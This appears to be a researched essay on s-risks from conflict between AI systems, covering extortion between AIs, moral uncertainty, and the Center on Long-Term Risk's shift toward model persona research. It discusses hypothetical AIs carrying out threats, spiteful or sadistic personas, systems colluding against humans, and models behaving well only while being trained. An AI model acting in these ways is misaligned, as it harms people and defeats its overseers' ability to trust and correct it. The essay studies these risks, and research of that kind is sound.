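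The builder could also make a much smaller threat. By Baumann's rules of thumb, to demand ten data centres it would need to commit only a tenth of one, instead of a whole one. Each threat carried out might therefore harm fewer minds. But the builder would risk so little that the caretaker would have to refuse almost every time to deter it, and threateners with few resources could also try.

A purely suffering-focused AI would not necessarily be the easiest to extort. An AI's willingness to concede depends on how much it cares about suffering compared with whatever else it could do with its resources. An AI that cares only about suffering values a data centre only as a means of preventing suffering. If it can use one to spare 50 million minds elsewhere from agony, it will value data centres exactly as the original caretaker does, however strongly it feels about suffering. An AI that also wants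 to create happy lives may be more reluctant to give in, because conceding would leave it fewer resources for creating them.

A lexical view creates a more serious problem. An updateless agent refuses a threat only if the chance that the threatener misjudges the agent is smaller than the demand divided by the harm. If preventing one mind's agony matters more than keeping any number of data centres, that fraction is effectively zero. The agent would then give in to any threatener that might make a mistake, unless it also considered the extreme suffering its concessions might cause, for instance by giving the threatener resources for the next threat.

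How bad successful extortion is also depends on the moral view. If the caretaker hands over ten data centres and no minds suffer, a strict negative utilitarian may see little harm, provided the builder doesn't use them to cause suffering. A classical utilitarian would count the happiness those data centres could have supported as a loss. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. People who mainly value good futures therefore have more reason to worry about successful threats than people who mainly want to prevent suffering, for whom failed threats are the greater concern.

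### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Few people are certain of any of these views, so averaging them may seem sensible. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in a view on which w is 1 and 10 percent confident in one on which w is 1,000. The average w is about 101, just high enough to favor the threat project.

That average assumes that both views value a good future equally and disagree only on how bad the threats are. They might instead agree on how bad the threats are, with the suffering-focused view valuing good futures a thousand times less. If the threats are worth −1 on both views, a good future is then worth 0.001 on the suffering-focused view and 1 on the other. The extinction project now gains about 0.009 and the threat project about 0.0002, so the extinction project does nearly 50 times as much good, even though the probabilities and the person's confidence in each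 view haven't changed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill demonstrate the same problem with a choice between a cautious option and a gamble. The cautious option has a 90 percent chance of a pleasant world much like ours without its worst flaws, a 5 percent chance of the best possible future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The gamble has a 70 percent chance of the best possible future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the worst possible future. They divide their confidence equally among three views of value: one with no limits, one with limits in both directions, and one with a limit only on how good things can get.

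If all three views agree on how much better the best possible future is than extinction, the gamble is far worse than extinction. By the paper's figures, it averages about −333 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1. But the paper also compares the views in pairs, assuming that the two without a lower limit agree on how bad suffering is and that the two with an upper limit agree on how good the best future is. The gamble then comes out about ten times as good as the cautious option.

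Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method that makes the gamble look so terrible. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using that method would have had to cut the unlimited view's weight to less than a billionth of what it was, just because there was more room for good things. The same objection applies to the average that favoured the threat project, because it also held the value of a good future fixed. But Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw strong conclusions about which method is right, and the two options come out almost equal under a third method that they find plausible.

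A lexical view can't be averaged with the others because it makes w infinite, so even a one in a million chance that it is right would settle every decision. One alternative is to imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to how likely it is to be true. Delegates for a view with 10 percent of the seats might secure a tenth of the budget for preventing the worst futures. They could also agree with other delegates on projects that many views support, such as preventing wars between AI systems.

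Some people would rather prevent extinction first, so that later generations can work out which view is correct and act on it. Extinction can't be undone, so this is a good reason to give survival some extra weight. But the argument applies least to the futures that s-risk researchers fear, because people with the time and power to settle such questions carefully could probably also prevent most executed threats. The danger is greatest if AI systems bind themselves to carry out threats before people have worked out which view is correct.

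## Why did these researchers choose conflict over the alignment of single systems?

People who give priority to suffering could campaign for farm animals instead of studying bargaining between AI systems, and the group behind the Center on Long-Term Risk used to put more of its effort into changing moral attitudes. The center's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) describes how this changed. After working largely apart from researchers who study extinction, the group spent several years asking them for feedback. Partly because of that feedback, it moved from public advocacy towards research on preventing s-risks, which it considered more pressing anyway. It was still quite unsure of its strategic goals at the end of 2018, but a year later it was publishing an agenda on conflict between AI systems.

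### The grounds given in 2019 and 2020

The agenda's preface describes s-risks from conflict as "among the most important, tractable, and neglected". Effective altruists usually compare problems by these three criteria: how much is at stake, how much good extra work would do, and how few people are already working on them. But the preface compares conflict only with other sources of s-risk, such as malevolence and accidents, and not with alignment.

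The argument about scale starts from the Cold War, when threats had already endangered civilisation. Clifton's 2020 agenda explains that AI could raise the stakes because more powerful parties can lose more when bargaining fails. AI systems might also make more credible commitments than people can, rewrite themselves or build successors, and predict one another better. Clifton adds that people with narrow but powerful AI tools could get into the same kind of conflict, so these failures don't require the independent, agent-like systems that most AI safety researchers worried about.

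Political scientists disagree about which distributions of power are safest, so Clifton treats it as uncertain whether a world with one dominant AI would be safer in this respect, even though it would seem to be.

The evidence that the problem was tractable was weaker. Researchers could draw on decades of work about war and bargaining, and machine-learning specialists were becoming interested in cooperation. The agenda lists many questions that nobody had explored. One is how society would change if people could make binding commitments to do anything. At present, the law doesn't usually let people who make threats ask to be jailed if they fail to carry them out. There was therefore something to study, but the answers might not affect how anyone builds AI. Clifton considers it an important open question whether this mostly theoretical research would help in governing AI.

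The group's skills probably mattered too. It thought that the best work on s-risks crosses several disciplines, and its agenda drew on computer science, economics, political science and philosophy. Clifton was doing a doctorate in statistics, and Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed surrogate goals, had worked for the group from 2016 to 2018. A small team could make progress on bargaining theory without large models or access to an AI company. In its plans for 2020, the group described its list of topics as a menu and expected the researchers' own ideas and motivation to determine much of what they published. However, the team lacked a lead researcher with academic experience, and in 2019 it had produced less written research than it intended.

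The Center on Long-Term Risk told donors that the case for its priorities assumed at least a 5 to 10 percent chance of transformative AI within about 20 years. Transformative AI would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The Center advised donors who rejected this or its other main assumptions to give elsewhere.

### Few people and little money

The Center on Long-Term Risk spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. By 2019 its parent organisation had won a two-year, $1 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder. The center's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* set a budget of $1.83 million for the equivalent of 13.7 full-time staff, almost twice as many as the year before.

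Growth then became less steady. A shortfall led the Center on Long-Term Risk to cut its original 2023 budget by 30 percent, and some staff took voluntary pay cuts, according to its *2023 fundraiser* (2023). Even so, the British charity's spending rose from £1.72 million in 2022 to £2.01 million in 2023, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. The Center's *Team* page in late 2026 lists nine staff, six of them researchers, and four affiliates who choose their own topics.

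The table compares these figures with rough estimates for AI safety as a whole. The safety estimates are in full-time equivalents. "Technical" covers alignment and related research, and "other" covers work such as policy.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Center's staff | 7.4 planned for 2020 | 9 in 2026 |
| Center's money | $994,000 budgeted for 2020 | £2.36 million spent in 2024 |
| Technical AI safety | 300 in 2022 | 600 in 2025 |
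| Other AI safety work | 100 in 2022 | 500 in 2025 |

The two estimates for AI safety use different methods, and the newer one also gives higher figures for earlier years, so the table may overstate the field's growth. AI safety is still far larger than the s-risk field, where 80,000 Hours counts fewer than 50 people, many of whom don't work on conflict.

The gap in funding is probably at least as wide. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 budget was about $134,000 per employee. At that rate, 600 technical researchers would cost about $80 million a year, and AI companies generally pay more than charities. *CLR Budget 2024* gives a median estimate of about $2.9 million for the center's core expenses in 2024, with $3.75 million budgeted.

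Suppose ten people work on conflict between AI systems and 600 on technical safety. One more person enlarges the first group by 10 percent and the second by about 0.17 percent. If progress depends on a field's percentage growth, the newcomer does more good in the larger field only if the product of its importance and tractability is over 60 times that of the smaller field.

Very small fields may not follow this rule, because they can lack the mentors, established methods and companies wanting the results that a large field offers. Someone who joins a field of ten people may spend years working out what the questions are.

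### What alignment would leave undone

If solving alignment also prevented conflict, the neglect of conflict would be a poor reason to study it. In 2022 Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni argued that technical work on conflict makes a difference only if two conditions hold. The first is that AI systems won't always avoid conflict, even when it is costly. The second is that either intent-aligned systems, which try to do what their overseers want, could still get into conflicts that the overseers wouldn't endorse, or developers could make even a misaligned system less prone to conflict.

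Private information, deals that neither side can trust and races to commit are all reasons to expect the first condition to hold. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) addresses the second condition. It considers only conflicts that the overseers, after careful reflection, would not have endorsed when they deployed the system. This excludes cases such as a government deliberately using an obedient AI to start an unjust war, since the main problem there is the government.

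Some work on conflict is alignment work. If an AI becomes spiteful because of something in its training data, and its developers didn't intend this, it is misaligned. Better methods for inspecting a model's inner workings could help with this as with any other misalignment.

Other conflicts could arise even between aligned systems, but only if an AI is bad at some part of cooperation or misunderstands what its overseers want, and consulting them also fails to prevent the mistake. Consultation sounds like good protection, since the caretaker would surely ask its governments before taking a 20 percent risk that two billion minds would suffer.

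But the governments may have made the crucial mistake years earlier, by approving a design that can't prove its intentions to other systems. The caretaker might also have changed the governments' preferences unintentionally, for example by presenting every dispute as a test of resolve. Or a catastrophe might have cut it off from them, so that it has to guess, possibly wrongly, how bad they would consider a particular conflict or how they would want it to think through a difficult bargain.

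Alignment also does nothing to stop a rival from making threats, and humane values like the caretaker's can even attract them.

The argument about misaligned systems is more tentative. Developers who have lost control of an AI's goals probably can't teach it a subtle bargaining policy. But Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think developers might still influence its character early in training, before it learns to behave well only because it knows it is being trained.

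The researchers imagine two AI systems that each report on the security of a vault, with developers keeping whichever system scores higher. Like other contests that reward beating an opponent, this could make the systems spiteful. Developers could avoid this by not making the systems compete, even if they didn't know how to make them honest.

They wouldn't need to predict exactly what the systems would want. Someone watching humans evolve might not have guessed what people would come to care about, but could have guessed from the competition among them that they would sometimes want to harm one another.

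Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think conflict research deserves some of the effort that goes into reducing existential risks from AI, but they accept that alignment research might be a better way to reduce conflict. They also assume, without arguing for it, that the expected losses from conflict are large enough to worry about.

### Too early or too late

Most remedies for conflict need some alignment first. A developer that can't control what its AI wants can't reliably give it a surrogate goal, so conflict research could be impossible to apply to a misaligned system. If alignment succeeds, though, the developer may have AI assistants that can study bargaining much faster than people can now, so the research may not be worth doing yet.

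This is a strong objection to spending years on every open problem in bargaining theory, but a weaker one to work on preventing mistakes that might happen before the assistants are ready. If an early system makes a binding commitment that rules out renegotiation, better research afterwards may not help. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni therefore recommend postponing questions that can wait and concentrating on how to use aligned assistants safely. They suggest writing a manual for overseers, which might tell them to stop their systems from reasoning about certain subjects, such as distant superintelligences.

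One of the three parts of DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda is about preparing AI assistants for research on safe Pareto improvements. When the agenda appeared in April, models were mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even after a lot of explanation, but they may soon improve. Faster improvement would strengthen the case for leaving theoretical questions to them and give people less time to prevent early mistakes.

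For systems that remain misaligned, the case for working on conflict depends on whether early training has a lasting influence. Removing rewards for spite seems easier than installing a surrogate goal, but a system that later acquires new goals might lose what it learned in early training.

### Is the field small because the problem is hard?

Researchers may have avoided conflict between AI systems because they saw no good way to work on it. 80,000 Hours knows of fewer high-impact opportunities to work on s-risks than on its top priorities, and advises people to understand the area well before pursuing concrete goals. Shah likewise thought other technical research could do more good unless s-risks far outweighed extinction.

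The Center on Long-Term Risk's own progress gives the objection some support. In February 2026, six years after Clifton's agenda appeared, the center held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make safe Pareto improvements more likely. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that outside participants stressed the need to clarify basic concepts and to test models for clearly bad behaviour. The agenda that followed the workshop treats a convincing pitch to AI companies as still to be written.

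Research on threats is also neglected for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. Few people give suffering enough weight to choose a career in preventing s-risks, and those who did had little contact with other AI safety researchers until about 2018. Researchers who study threats may also hesitate to publish their ideas, which makes it harder for others to join them.

In 2021 the center wanted to build a field around bargaining between AI systems that learn, and some outsiders have since taken up related questions. Carnegie Mellon University now has a laboratory for cooperative AI, where Oesterheld is assistant director, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has helped pay for the center's work on spite. This shows that researchers can find useful questions to study, but not that the answers will prevent threats from being carried out. Nobody can test that until AI systems face disputes much more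 serious than those in today's experiments.

### Measures that could backfire

Trying to prevent conflict between AI systems could cause harm, because systems that become better at cooperating with one another might also become better at colluding against humans. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni mention this danger but do not analyze it.

The danger is greater when researchers don't know which future they are preparing for. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* introduced a programme on "strategic readiness" to work out when and how an intervention would reliably reduce s-risks. Its researchers planned to work through detailed scenarios of near-term AI progress and identify the conditions in which to act. The center says they have since developed tools for deciding whether a measure, including their own proposals on personas and safe Pareto improvements, might make things worse.

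DiGiovanni distinguishes the robustness of an intervention's implementation (whether it has its intended effect) from the robustness of its outcome (whether that effect is good). For example, training the caretaker to make smaller demands might not change its behaviour in a serious dispute, or it might work and let the builder take more.

This is one reason the center favours safe Pareto improvements. A measure that leads an AI to demand more can make a clash more likely, and one that leads it to demand less can leave it open to exploitation. An improvement that leaves demands unchanged avoids both problems, but it can fail if parties change their demands because they expect to use it.

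DiGiovanni also wants to limit what the center asks of AI companies. He would start with clear mistakes, such as a model recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, because broader changes to how models bargain could have large, harmful side effects. He thinks such mistakes might appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to future ones.

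These precautions make sense, but outsiders can't easily judge how well they work. Much of the strategic readiness research is unpublished.

Some of the center's researchers have also contributed to a more basic challenge. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé develop ways to set aside consequences when people have no idea which choice would improve them. According to the summary on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, this favours helping people and animals in the near term over trying to influence the distant future. If the effects of work on AI conflict are that unclear, the same reasoning would favour other work. Robustness research might answer the challenge by finding measures whose effects are clearer, but researchers can't assume that such measures exist.

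### From threats to harmful personalities

The center's first priority for 2021 was conflict, and its second was malevolence. It planned to study how AI systems might come to want suffering for its own sake, but wasn't sure how important this was compared with conflict. Taylor's measurement agenda still focused on suffering that AI systems might deliberately create during a conflict.

The larger change came in 2025. The Center on Long-Term Risk expected many technical remedies to reach AI systems through companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers, so it wanted to become known for experiments that these groups would find useful. It considered studying how models acquire personas, how they behave in long interactions with one another, and how they could help with research on strategy. It planned to choose among these topics based on how tractable they were, its team's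 abilities and opportunities for collaboration, and it chose personas.

Clifton stepped down as executive director in January of the same year. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over, with Taylor in charge of research, but she left in August. Niels Warncke then led the experiments. These leadership changes may have affected the choice of topics, though the center doesn't give them as a reason.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* says that earlier experimental work focused mainly on suffering caused by conflict. The new agenda also covers systems that might create suffering without any dispute, because they are sadistic, spiteful or too eager to punish. A reason it gives for this choice is that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely", so the center prefers research that could be useful in many futures.

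Personas also appeal to researchers with other priorities. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) say that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce both extinction risks and s-risks. This makes collaboration easier, but it also brings the center closer to the work it originally left to others, because studying how training shapes one model's character is a form of alignment research. The center's research differs mainly because it focuses on what happens when alignment fails. The center considers an AI that is indifferent to people much less dangerous than one that wants to hurt them.

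### Are threats still the main concern?

By late 2026 the center had divided its main work between personas and safe Pareto improvements. Four of its six staff researchers did experiments and two did conceptual work. Six of its eight summer fellows studied personas, one studied safe Pareto improvements and one studied broader strategy. Its *Research* page listed 15 publications from 2026, nine about personas and six about bargaining or safe Pareto improvements.

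These numbers don't mean the center considers threats less dangerous than it did in 2019. Experiments may simply need more people than theory does, and fellows may choose the subject that best suits their skills. The center also says it is short of people to work on safe Pareto improvements. In August 2026 it ran a four-week online course to find potential hires.

The center's current mission statement gives equal prominence to harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. The center calls its 2020 page on priority areas outdated, but considers Clifton's agenda from the same year still influential. Its review of 2025 still described reducing conflict as the main subject of its research, even though the new persona agenda extends beyond conflict.

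Threats still seem to be one of the center's two main concerns, but no longer clearly the first. The emphasis changed because the center is uncertain how catastrophe might happen and is looking for problems that researchers can study now, not because a new estimate showed that executed threats are unlikely. The two concerns overlap, because a spiteful AI might carry out a threat after the target has refused. In mid-2026 the center decided to narrow its persona research to malevolent personas, which could increase the overlap.
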